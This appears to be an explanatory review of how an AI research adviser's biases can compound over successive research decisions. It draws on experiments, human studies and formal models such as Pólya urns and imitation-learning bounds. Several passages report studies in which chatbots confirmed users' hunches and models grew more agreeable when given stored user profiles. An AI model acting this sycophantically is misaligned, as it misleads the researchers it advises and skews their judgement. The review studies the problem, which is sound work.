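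The other instruction was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the agent had seen. This helped the two GPT models about half as much as the first instruction did, barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy, and lowered MiniMax M2.5's by 12.5 points.

These instructions should help agents that fail to look at opposing documents, and the results for the GPT models fit that. GLM-5's result is harder to explain. It already opened the opposing documents in most runs, and the first instruction hardly changed this, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points. Perhaps the instruction changed how it weighed what it had read. Xiao and Yu treat it as a hypothesis that the instruction should match the stage at which a model fails. The suggested answer was always wrong in these runs, so they can't show whether the same instructions would lead an agent to abandon a correct one.

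The experiment is also much simpler than real research. The documents typically have 17 or 18 words, and the agents had between 3 and 12 calls. In the test of order, several models declined to choose an answer in most runs (89% for GLM-5, 67% for Sonnet 4.6 and 64% for Haiku 4.5). Refusals don't count as wrong answers, so GLM-5's small effect may partly reflect how often it refused. Language models graded the answers, and the count of wrong answers includes some that merely mention the wrong candidate. Xiao and Yu show how a starting point changes the evidence an agent gathers and the conclusion it draws, but each run has one fixed question, so no agent used its conclusion to choose a new one.

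### People who take an AI's advice

If an AI only gives advice, a person can still notice that the evidence is one-sided. Batista and Griffiths used a version of Wason's task, in which a chatbot supplied the examples, to test how well people do this. The rule this time was that all three numbers are even. The researchers recruited 557 people online, showed them 2-4-6, and asked them to state a rule and rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, then presented another sequence that fitted the true rule, and the participants answered again, for three rounds in all.

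Participants did not know that the chatbot chose its sequences in different ways. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12 from a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess, or 2-8-14 from one instructed to contradict it. Another version ignored the guess and used a list of random even numbers. A default version had no instructions about how to choose sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
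|---|---|---|
| From a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behavior | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth version, the chatbot was instructed to be enthusiastic and make participants feel intelligent, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The default chatbot had no instruction to agree, but its participants did about as badly as those whose chatbot was designed to confirm their guesses, and they also became more confident.

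Discovery differed by 5.7 points between the confirming and contradicting versions, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason contradiction did not help more is that an example chosen to rule out one guess can fit another that is just as narrow. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2", but it fits "increases in equal steps". Random even numbers break all such patterns at once. For a research team, this suggests that an adviser who argues against the current hypothesis is a poor substitute for evidence selected without regard to any hypothesis.

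Uneven dropout weakens the comparison of confidence. In the random version, 16.1% of participants gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version. The task also had nothing at stake and was brief, with the median participant finishing in 5.4 minutes.

#### Why careful reasoning does not protect them

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even someone who reasons perfectly can be misled in the same way, so the participants' mistakes need not come from seeking confirmation. Suppose the invented team considers ability and effort equally likely to be the problem, and asks the adviser for a typical transcript of a failed task. If ability is the problem, 80% of transcripts of failed tasks show confusion, and if effort is the problem, 20% do. Seeing confusion in a randomly chosen transcript should therefore raise the team's belief that ability is the problem from 50%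 to 80%, and seeing none should lower it to 20%.

Now suppose the team mentions a hunch about ability, and the adviser selects a transcript as though the hunch were true. The team will see confusion 80% of the time, so its belief in ability will rise on average to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. A second team with a hunch about effort will likewise become 68% sure of effort on average. If half of all teams start with each hunch, their average belief in ability stays at exactly 50%, so the teams become more confident in their hunches without learning anything as a group.

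The general result works in the same way. Let *d*<sub>0</sub> be the first piece of evidence and *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>) the belief it supports in each hypothesis *h*. The person draws a hunch *h*\* from these beliefs, and the chatbot produces a new example *d*<sub>1</sub> from *p*(*d* | *h*\*) instead of from the true process. The person updates by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>, *d*<sub>1</sub>) = *p*(*d*<sub>1</sub> | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>) / Σ<sub>*h*′</sub> *p*(*d*<sub>1</sub> | *h*′) *p*(*h*′ | *d*<sub>0</sub>)

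The average result weights each possible *d*<sub>1</sub> by how often it occurs, which is Σ<sub>*h*\*</sub> *p*(*d*<sub>1</sub> | *h*\*) *p*(*h*\* | *d*<sub>0</sub>). This sum is also the denominator, so the two cancel, and the average belief after the example equals the belief before it, *p*(*h* | *d*<sub>0</sub>). But if the chatbot keeps drawing examples from the same hunch, the person becomes more and more certain of it.

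The person's only error is assuming that the examples came from an impartial source. In research, this applies most directly when an adviser picks transcripts, cites papers or summarizes a literature. It applies less well when the adviser proposes an experiment, because the adviser chooses the test but the model under study determines the result, which may surprise the adviser. The adviser can avoid such surprises only by choosing tests that would give the same result under either explanation.

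#### Biases that people pick up from an AI

An adviser may also change the judgments people make without its advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

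Another 50 people then did the task with the network's help. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before they used the network, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. Over six blocks of trials with it, the rate in their first answers rose from 50.7% to 61.4%. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

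When the participants worked with other people's answers instead, their judgements did not shift detectably. They also changed their answer in 11% of cases when another person disagreed, compared with 33% when the network did. This is partly because the human answers were less biased to begin with. The label also mattered, since participants who believed that the network's answers came from a person picked up less of the bias.

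The network amplified the bias because the labels it learned from were noisy, and the same may happen with research advisers. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias toward "sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it labeled every set "sad", because always giving the slightly more common answer is the best way to predict labels that have no pattern. Researchers' choices at forks are presumably noisy as well, so an adviser trained to predict them could turn a 53 to 47 preference among researchers into a firm recommendation in nearly every case.

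In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. After working with it, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6, an increase of about a twelfth of the algorithm's bias. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

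None of these tasks resembles choosing an experiment, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the bias lasts. If something similar happens in research, though, an ability-first adviser could affect the team's decisions even after the team stops using it, because some of its influence would remain in the team's own habits of judgement.

#### When the adviser remembers the person

Many chatbots now store information about their users, so the adviser's record can include the researcher's opinions as well as past experiments. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared models' personal advice with and without that history. A short stored profile of the user increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, while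 GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with an artificial history that belonged to no user. As in Xiao and Yu's experiments, the differences between models are large, and the questions concerned everyday life.

In a 2026 essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Staiman and Zhou argue that the same could happen in research. An assistant that has learned a researcher's assumptions may word its searches in the researcher's terms, rank supporting sources first, and miss work that uses other vocabulary. They write that access to the literature does not solve this, because "Retrieval broadens the available evidence; it does not automatically broaden the question." They suggest that researchers ask a question before revealing their preferred answer, and check whether the assistant's memory has stored a past opinion as a fact.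 They present no data, but GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to search for the suggested name fits what they describe.

One reader objected that science already depends on people with strong and conflicting beliefs, and that a bias can be useful as long as it is personal. This is a fair point about assistants that mirror their users. If a hundred researchers each have an assistant that reinforces a different hunch, the field may still explore many directions, even if each researcher is overconfident. But the objection does not justify a bias that all hundred assistants share.

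### What is known about working researchers

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how scientists respond to AI-generated hypotheses. The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge hypotheses that 26 AI systems had generated from the problems in their own papers. The 6,749 scientists who replied each received five hypotheses. They rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

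The systems offered a limited range of options. Models without an explicit reasoning stage produced hypotheses that closely resembled each other, even when different companies had made the models, while reasoning models produced more varied ones. Every system proposed null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, less often than the scientists did. In the invented example, a null hypothesis would be that the length of the plan makes no difference to the score once difficulty is held constant. Testing a null hypothesis can rule out a direction, so a system that seldom proposes them will tend to suggest further steps along the current path.

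The scientists then narrowed the range again, because they were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Likelihood of truth also affected their willingness to adopt an idea more than twice as much as novelty did. So even when a model proposes an idea far from the researcher's own, the researcher may pass over it. Scientists may have good reasons for the ideas they already hold, so this preference isn't necessarily a bias. But it means that having a researcher choose among suggestions won't automatically correct for a model that stays close to the researcher's starting point.

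Bao and colleagues also looked at 39 million papers and found that the share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling in medicine and social science but rose after the release of ChatGPT. That matches the survey, but the timing alone cannot show that AI advice caused the change.

The survey measured what scientists said they would do, but nobody tracked what they did next. Research on the quality of AI ideas has gone further. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites a 2025 study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, that compares how AI-generated and human research ideas turn out when someone carries them out. But that study concerns the value of individual ideas. No known experiment gives AI suggestions to some working researchers and not to others, then tracks which questions the two groups ask after their first results. Any claim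 that an adviser's leaning in one decision carries over to the next is still an inference from studies of agents in fictional worlds and of people judging numbers, faces and dots.

Without such a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much an adviser contributed to a decision. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) observes that no one can see whether a person really chose a question that an AI had ranked first. It recommends that a named researcher be accountable for each question, give reasons for pursuing it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. This makes clear who is responsible, and having to give reasons may lead the researcher to reconsider. It is less useful for detecting whether the AI has tilted the choice of questions. The ability-first team could give excellent reasons for each of its experiments, and Glickman and Sharot's participants underestimated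 how much the biased algorithm influenced their judgement.

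## Under what conditions do early biases outweigh late ones?

Nobody has measured how much of an adviser's lean carries over from one research decision to the next, but simple models show the consequences of each possible answer. For the invented team, whether a five-point lean toward ability tests has more effect at decision one or at decision nine depends on whether the decisions in between strengthen or weaken an early lean.

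### A chain of decisions

Let *d*<sub>*t*</sub> be the deviation at decision *t*, meaning how far the team's chance of choosing an ability test lies above what the evidence warrants. Let *b*<sub>*t*</sub> be the tilt that the adviser adds at that decision. Persistence, written *a*, is the factor that multiplies the deviation between one decision and the next. Then

*d*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *a d*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*<sub>*t*+1</sub>

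If the team starts with no deviation, then *d*<sub>1</sub> = *b*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> = *a b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, and *d*<sub>3</sub> = *a*²*b*<sub>1</sub> + *a b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>. Each decision multiplies every earlier tilt by *a*, so after *T* decisions the tilt at step *s* has weight *a*<sup>*T*−*s*</sup>. The table gives the weights for ten decisions with equal tilts.

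| Persistence | Weight of first tilt | Weight of tenth tilt | Share of total from first three | Share of total from last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 | 1 | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 1 | 11% | 55% |

At a persistence of 1.2, a five-point lean at decision one grows to 26 points by decision ten, and the same lean at decision nine grows to only 6. At 0.8, the early lean shrinks to 0.7 points and the late one to 4.

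Persistence is above 1 when acting on a lean creates further reasons to go the same way. For example, the adviser's small push led to the team's first ability test, and the time saved by the team's test generator is now a bigger push in the same direction. Persistence is 1 when something preserves a deviation without adding to it, such as a project plan that the team follows but never revisits. It is below 1 when the influence of old decisions wears off, which can happen because the adviser sees only the latest results, new people join, or the team has mapped the difficulty threshold so well that another ability test would add little.

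A project can pass through all three conditions. If persistence varies, the weight of a tilt is the product of all the persistence factors that come after it, so one low factor can offset many high ones. Suppose persistence is 1.2 throughout except between decisions five and six, when the team reconsiders its whole approach and keeps only a fifth of its deviation. The weight of the first tilt drops from 5.2 to 0.86. The sixth tilt now has the largest weight, 2.1, because it is the earliest one after the reconsideration.

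A constant bias can do harm even when its effects fade. If the adviser adds five points at every decision and 80% of the deviation carries over to the next, the deviation climbs toward 25 points, where the five points added each time equal the amount that fades. Most of that deviation comes from recent advice, so it would halve within about three decisions if the team stopped consulting the adviser.

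At 1.2, the formula would put the same constant lean above 50 points by decision seven. But an even-handed team already chooses ability tests half the time, so the lean can add at most 50 points. The team would then be choosing ability tests every time, and any further tilt in that direction would change nothing, so the early tilts matter even more than they do in the formula.

### The next choice and the whole record

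These weights describe the team's lean at decision ten, but the diagnosis depends on all ten experiments, and an early tilt can affect more of them than a late one. The total effect of a tilt at step *s* on the record is the sum of the deviations it causes at every decision from *s* onward, which is 1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*<sup>*T*−*s*</sup>.

With a persistence of 0.8, the first tilt has a weight of 4.5 and the tenth has a weight of 1. A five-point tilt at decision one adds an average of 0.22 ability tests to the record, compared with 0.09 for the same tilt at decision nine. The first tilt has ten times the weight of the last at a persistence of 1, and 26 times at 1.2.

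Early tilts dominate the team's latest choice only if persistence is above 1, but any positive persistence is enough for them to dominate the accumulated evidence. Two people studying the same project could therefore disagree about whether early or late decisions mattered more, because one looked at the team's latest choice and the other at the evidence it had accumulated.

### Tilts that add up and tilts that cancel

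The direction of the tilts matters as much as their timing. With a persistence of 1, ten tilts of 0.02 in the same direction add up to 0.20. If each tilt's direction is random and independent, some cancel, and the total is typically only about 0.06 in size (0.02 × √10), because it grows with the square root of the number of tilts.

The gap between 0.20 and 0.06 widens as a project goes on. After a hundred decisions, aligned tilts have ten times the effect of random ones, provided persistence stays at 1 and the deviation has room to grow. If persistence is 0.8, the ratio never exceeds 3, however long the project runs, because only the last few tilts count and they are too few for random ones to cancel much.

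Consulting a different model at each decision would turn aligned biases into random ones only if the models were biased in different directions. The results of Trehan and Chopra and of Bao and colleagues suggest that models partly share their biases. Switching between these models would cancel the part of their biases that differs but not the part they share.

### The Pólya urn

In the chain, someone has to supply a number for persistence, whereas in the Pólya urn persistence results from a rule of reinforcement. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same color. If red stands for an ability test and black for an effort test, the chance of each kind of test is proportional to the number of balls of its color, so every test makes another of the same kind more likely.

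The share of red balls eventually settles, but at different values in different runs. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classic result that every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely from this start. Pemantle writes that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept this, and that researchers in many fields have rediscovered it under names such as "lock-in".

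Suppose someone forces the first draw to be red rather than black. The urn then holds two red balls out of three instead of one out of three. With *R* red balls among *N*, the next draw adds a red ball with probability *R*/*N*, so the expected share of red afterwards is (*R* + *R*/*N*)/(*N* + 1), which simplifies to *R*/*N*. Later draws therefore don't change the expected share, so forcing the first draw to be red rather than black raises the expected long-run share of red by the full 1/3.

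After draw *n* + 1, the urn holds *n* + 3 balls, so forcing that draw moves the expected long-run share by 1/(*n* + 3). Forcing the tenth draw moves it by 1/12, a quarter of the effect of forcing the first.

A deviation in the share of red balls neither grows nor fades on average, so its persistence is exactly 1. Early draws still outweigh late ones, because each new ball makes up a smaller fraction of the urn as it fills. If an adviser adds five percentage points to the chance of red at each of the first ten draws, the expected final share of red rises by eight percentage points, and about half of that rise comes from the first three draws.

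The advantage of early biases depends on the urn starting nearly empty. If it begins with ten balls of each color, forcing the first draw moves the expected share by 1/21 and forcing the tenth moves it by 1/30, so the two effects are similar in size. By analogy, an adviser's opening suggestion should have the most influence in a new field, where a single experiment provides much of what is known.

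### Why the order of the draws can be irrelevant

Page classes the Pólya urn as a process that depends on how many times each outcome has occurred, but not on the order. This seems to contradict the calculation that the first draw has four times the influence.

Both statements are true because they hold different things fixed. Page compares histories with the same tally. Forcing the first draw to be red changes the tally, because the extra red ball makes red more likely in the next nine draws. After ten draws, an urn whose first draw was red contains eight red balls on average, and one whose first draw was black contains four. One of the four extra balls comes from the first draw, and the other three come from later draws that it influenced. Forcing the tenth draw makes a difference of only one red ball, because no draws have followed it yet.

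Studying only finished projects can mislead someone about which decisions had the most influence. Pemantle explains that the urn's draws have the same probabilities as flips of a coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand, so every draw is equally informative about the final share. Learning that the first draw was red raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does learning only that the tenth draw was red. In a large archive of urn-like projects, the tenth decision would therefore predict the outcome as well as the first, even though changing it would have had only a quarter of the effect of changing the first. Finding out which decision has more influence requires intervening in the choice.

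### Stronger and weaker reinforcement

In a Pólya urn, a two-to-one lead makes the leading option exactly twice as likely. Reinforcement may be stronger or weaker than that. Suppose the chance of each option is proportional to its count raised to a power α. With two red balls and one black, the chance of red is 67% when α is 1, 80% when α is 2, and 59% when α is 1/2.

Small changes in α lead to very different long-run results, which Pemantle illustrates with models of market share and nerve cell growth. When α is above 1, one option eventually takes every draw, and early chance fluctuations decide which, so the better option can lose. When α is 1, the options end up with random shares, and when it is below 1, their shares become equal. A team with α above 1 would reach a point after which no realistic tilt could change its direction.

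Page's Balancing Process reverses the reinforcement. After each draw, someone adds a ball of the opposite color, so a run of red makes black more likely. The share of each color always returns to one half, and the effect of any single draw fades. A research group would behave like this if it deliberately tested whichever explanation it had neglected.

Forcing the first draw in the Balancing Process immediately changes the share of red balls by 1/3, as in the Pólya urn but in the opposite direction. After ten draws, that change has shrunk to 1/66. Forcing the tenth draw changes the share by 1/12, which is 5.5 times as much. Unlike in the Pólya urn, a draw's influence on the urn's contents after ten draws rises steadily from the first draw to the last.

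In principle, a little balancing is enough to remove long-run dependence entirely. In an urn studied by Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the color drawn and a smaller number of the other color. Pemantle notes that each color's share approaches one half even when each draw adds 1,000 balls of the color drawn and only 1 of the other.

But the return is extremely slow. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, it holds 1,001 of one color and 2 of the other after the first draw. By the growth rates that Pemantle reports, the number of draws must grow by a factor of about 10<sup>150</sup> to halve a deviation. No real project could make that many draws, so in practice this urn behaves as though the first draw decided the outcome.

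Page also describes two urns in which the order of the draws matters. Early draws have more influence in one, and late draws have more in the other. In his Burden of History Process, each draw keeps adding more balls of its color in later periods. After ten draws, the first draw directly accounts for 512 of the 1,023 added balls and the tenth for just one. In his Strong Path-dependent Process, each draw adds twice as many balls as the draw before it, so the tenth accounts for 512 and the first for one. Forcing the first draw moves the expected share by 1/3, even counting its influence on later draws, while forcing the tenth moves it by almost 1/2. A project resembles the second urn if its later experiments are much larger than its early ones and correspondingly more influential in the team's next decisions.

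### Choices that close off other choices

Research decisions can remove options for good, unlike draws from a Pólya urn, where at least one ball of each color always remains. A team may spend the money that the alternative needed, or use up the only participants who had not yet seen the treatment.

Page uses the Ergodic Theorem to show why closing off options matters. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route, however unlikely, from any state to any other, it settles into the same long-run pattern whatever its early history. Closing off options breaks the last condition, so history can then matter permanently, even without reinforcement.

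A tree of five successive decisions with two options each has 32 possible endpoints. The first choice removes 16 of them, the next removes 8, and the last removes one. By this count, the first choice matters sixteen times as much as the last.

However, ruling out more endpoints does not always lose more value. Suppose each of the 32 endpoints has a value drawn independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and the team knows the values and chooses perfectly except at one decision, which it makes by tossing a coin. If that is the first decision, the team can still pick the best of the remaining 16, and its expected result drops from 0.97 to 0.94. If it is the last decision, the expected result drops to 0.73, because half the time the team misses the best endpoint and has no later decision to make up for it.

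An early bias outweighs later ones if all the endpoints on one side of the first fork share the same flaw. If every ability-first path leads to the planning diagnosis and the real problem is effort, then starting with ability produces the wrong diagnosis whatever the four later choices are. Losing half the tree therefore matters most when the endpoints within each half are similar, and least when good answers are spread throughout the tree or paths from both halves can lead to the same diagnosis.

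Page goes further and argues that exclusion, rather than reinforcement, is the real cause of path dependence in many famous cases. He imagines a salesperson who visits people at random and offers one of two typewriter keyboards. If each sale makes that keyboard more valuable to others but doesn't affect its rival, sales of one will accelerate, and eventually sales of the other will too. In his example with five people, everyone ends up owning both keyboards whatever the order of the visits. The order has a lasting effect only if buying one keyboard makes the other less attractive.

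The same reasoning applies to the generator, which made ability tests easier to run without making effort tests harder. With unlimited time, the team would eventually run both kinds, and its early investment would affect only which came first. With only ten decisions, each ability test takes the place of an effort test. Page lists time, money and attention among the constraints that have this effect, and all three are scarce in research.

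A team can also close off an option by trusting the results it has seen. Pemantle discusses the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms that pay off at different, unknown rates. A player who always picks the arm with the better record may abandon the better arm after some early bad luck. Suppose one arm pays 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the player tries each once and then follows the record. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, the better arm fails and the worse one pays. The better arm's average is then zero, while the other's always stays above zero, so the player never tries the better arm again.

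In a bandit problem, early bad luck has a more lasting effect than early good luck. The player keeps using an arm that did well and so discovers its true rate, but stops using an arm that did badly and so misses the evidence that could correct the first impression. An adviser that recommends dropping a research direction after one disappointing result may therefore do more lasting damage than one that recommends pursuing a direction too eagerly, provided the team has enough decisions left to notice that the pursuit isn't working.

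### What imitation learning adds

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in programs that learn by copying an expert. For example, a program might watch an expert drive a racing car and learn to predict what the expert would do. A standard statistical evaluation would measure its error rate in the situations the expert encountered. But once the program is driving, its own actions determine what it encounters. A small steering error can take it to the edge of the track, where the expert never went, so it has no example to follow.

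Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound when a program imitates an expert. If the program's error rate is ε in the situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then over *T* steps the program's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε.

A simplified case shows where the square comes from. Suppose the program has a chance ε of making an error at each step, and after one error every remaining step goes wrong. An error at the first step makes *T* steps wrong, an error at the second makes *T* − 1 wrong, and an error at the last makes one wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or about *T*²ε/2 when *T* is large. An error at the first step makes *T* times as many steps wrong as an error at the last, which is the same ratio that a persistence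 of 1 gives for the effect on the whole record.

If the program could recover from each error immediately, the total extra cost would be only *T*ε and timing would not matter. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a more general bound of *uT*ε. Here ε is measured in the situations that the program itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, *u* stays small however long the task is. If not, *u* can be as large as *T*, which raises the bound to *T*²ε.

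Both results are upper bounds, so they describe the worst case, not the typical one. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training, it is given the correct previous item and errs 1% of the time. In use, it is given its own previous prediction, so a single error makes the following predictions wrong until a second error cancels it. Over 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 29 mistakes. A program that recovered immediately after each error would make about one, while the bound allows a mistake at every step.

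How fast errors grow also depends on whether choices come from a fixed list, such as moves in chess, or are continuous, such as the force a robot applies. For choices from a list, known results show that error grows no faster than a power of the number of steps. For continuous choices, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially, even when the system it controls would settle down if left alone.

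The proof uses two systems that fit the recorded examples equally well. Corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other, so an imitator that copies the expert closely is bound to destabilize one of them. In a simulation of such a system, random inputs caused larger errors at first than the trained imitators did. But the errors from random inputs did not accumulate, and by the end they were smaller than the errors caused by every imitator's systematic but mistaken corrections.

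The simulated system alone has a persistence below 1, and the imitator's responses push it above 1. If research works similarly, persistence depends on the adviser and the laboratory together. The same adviser might be harmful in a group that feeds every result back into the next prompt but not in one that regularly starts from scratch. Simchowitz and colleagues also find that plain copying works well when the expert's examples are varied enough to cover the situations the imitator may encounter. An adviser trained only on tidy published projects would presumably lack examples of how to recover from a bad start.

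In driving, an imitator errs when it departs from what the expert would do. In research, however, no expert defines the correct choice when two next steps are both reasonable, so a team that chooses an ability test first hasn't made an error. The *T*² bound is therefore better evidence that small departures can compound than an estimate of how much an adviser's bias would.

### What the models leave out

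All of these models treat decisions as steps of equal size, but in a real project the first decision might choose the subject of three years' work and the ninth might choose the color scale of a plot. An adviser's tilt may also change size. It could be largest at the start, when little evidence constrains the recommendation, or it could grow as the context fills with the adviser's own summaries. With a persistence of 0.8, a tilt at decision one would need to be about seven times as large as one at decision ten to affect the team's final lean equally, and nobody has measured whether tilts differ by that much.

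An urn of red and black balls also has its options fixed in advance, whereas an experiment can suggest an explanation that nobody on the team had considered. Such a discovery could make an early lean toward one of the two original explanations irrelevant. It could also make the lean more important, if pursuing only one of them leads to the discovery.

Most importantly, the urns leave out evidence. Drawing red adds a red ball whether or not red is the right answer, but an ability test can produce evidence against the ability explanation. For example, the model under study might pass the hardest planning tasks once someone rewords the instructions. The chain's single number depends largely on how often such results occur and whether the team treats them as a reason to change course.

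## When does evidence pull a tilted line of research back?

A surprising result can undo a lean, which lowers average persistence in the chain model. Suppose the invented team's deviation would grow by a fifth from one decision to the next without surprises, a persistence of 1.2, but some experiments contradict the ability explanation so clearly that the team becomes even-handed again. If one experiment in ten has this effect, average persistence falls to 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, and the lean still grows on average. The lean fades on average only if more than one experiment in six has this effect. At one in four, for example, average persistence is 0.9.

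### The case for self-correction

Evidence can correct a team that chooses its questions badly, because the team doesn't control the answers. If the model in the example is really holding back, the planning explanation will sooner or later predict the wrong scores, for instance on hard tasks that need little planning. Researchers elsewhere may try to reproduce the finding, and they can make a reputation by showing that it is wrong. Even if nobody doubts the diagnosis, the team will eventually act on it by training the model to plan better. The score will stay near 20%, and funders will lose interest in planning.

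The American philosopher Charles Peirce built this confidence into his definition of truth, which Legg, a philosopher who defends Peirce's account, quotes as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Peirce later retreated from some of the talk of fate, but he still held that a sound method, applied for long enough, corrects its own errors. This claim is about inquiry without a deadline, and it assumes that people conduct the inquiry properly.

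Philosophers of science have since argued over how much of science had to turn out as it did. Contingentists think a field could have taken a different course and been just as successful. Inevitabilists think any successful investigation of the same subject would have reached much the same results. Kinzel's *State of the field* surveys the dispute and finds that even defining the two positions is hard. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* narrows the dispute by setting conditions for an interesting alternative science, which would have to concern the same subject as ours, succeed, and reach results incompatible with ours.

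By that standard, most differences between the two invented teams don't count. One team knows how scores fall with difficulty and the other knows how they change with instructions, and anyone could combine these findings. History would matter in the stronger sense only if both teams had working diagnoses that contradicted each other.

A middle position is that some results become inevitable once certain contingent conditions are met. This seems right for research decisions. Any competent group that varied the instructions would find the rise from 20% to 27%, but whether anyone varies them can depend on the adviser.

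The problem of unconceived alternatives is a harder objection to the idea that research corrects itself. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best explanation they had without thinking of others that fit their evidence equally well, including some that later scientists accepted. Experiments can rule out explanations a team has considered, but they don't supply the ones it hasn't thought of. An AI adviser might suggest a missing explanation, but if its suggestions cover a narrow range, as Bao and colleagues found for many models, a team that relies on it for alternatives may consider only a few.

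### When more evidence strengthens a false belief

Peirce's convergence resembles the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent observations approaches the true value. But the observations are not independent if people's beliefs affect how they read each new one.

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, review experiments in which people with different first impressions moved further apart after seeing the same evidence. In one, by the psychologists Darley and Gross, 70 students saw a nine-year-old girl in either a well-off suburb or a poor inner-city neighborhood. Half of each group then estimated her reading level in school grades, averaging 4.29 for the suburban group and 3.90 for the inner-city group. The other half first watched the same video of the girl answering questions with mixed success, and their averages were 4.67 and 3.71. The gap between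 the groups was 0.39 of a grade without the video and 0.96 with it.

Poor early evidence can also keep people from learning from better evidence later. Bruner and Potter showed about 90 people blurred pictures that gradually came into focus. The final images were equally sharp for everyone, but fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur recognized the pictures, compared with over half of those who started with a light blur. Rabin and Schrag treat this as a separate problem, because people may have ignored the later evidence rather than misread it.

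#### The model

Rabin and Schrag model misreading with a single probability. One of two hypotheses, A or B, is true, and a person initially thinks they are equally likely. The person then receives a series of independent signals, each pointing to the true hypothesis with a probability θ greater than one half.

While the hypotheses seem equally likely, the person reads every signal correctly. Once one seems more likely, the person reads supporting signals correctly but misreads a contrary signal as a supporting one with probability *q*. The person is unaware of this bias and updates by Bayes' rule as though every reading were accurate. The resulting belief depends only on how many more signals the person has read as favoring A than as favoring B.

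Suppose B is true but A is ahead. A signal for B arrives with probability θ, and the person reads it correctly with probability 1 − *q*, so the person sees evidence for the truth with probability θ(1 − *q*). Every other signal looks like support for A. The false belief therefore gains ground on average if

θ(1 − *q*) < 1/2, or equivalently *q* > 1 − 1/(2θ).

For θ = 0.6 the threshold is 1/6, and for θ = 0.75 it is 1/3. Rabin and Schrag prove that the same condition determines the long-run outcome. At or below the threshold, a person who adopts the false belief always abandons it eventually and ends up certain of the truth. Above it, the person may never get back to even odds, however much evidence arrives. The table gives the probability of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis after unlimited evidence.

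| Chance of misreading a contrary signal | Signals correct 60% of the time | Signals correct 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 18% | 0 |
| 1/3 | 26% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 34% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 38% | 22% |

When each signal has a 60% chance of being correct (θ = 0.6), someone who decides after one signal and ignores the rest is wrong 40% of the time. Someone who considers unlimited evidence but misreads three quarters of the contrary signals is still wrong 38% of the time.

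#### First impressions

The formulas behind the table also show how much the first signal matters. With θ at 0.6 and *q* at 1/3, a person whose first signal is misleading ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis 51% of the time, compared with 9% if the first signal is accurate. Without misreading, both figures would be zero. The first signal is no more informative than the others, but it determines which later signals the person is liable to misread.

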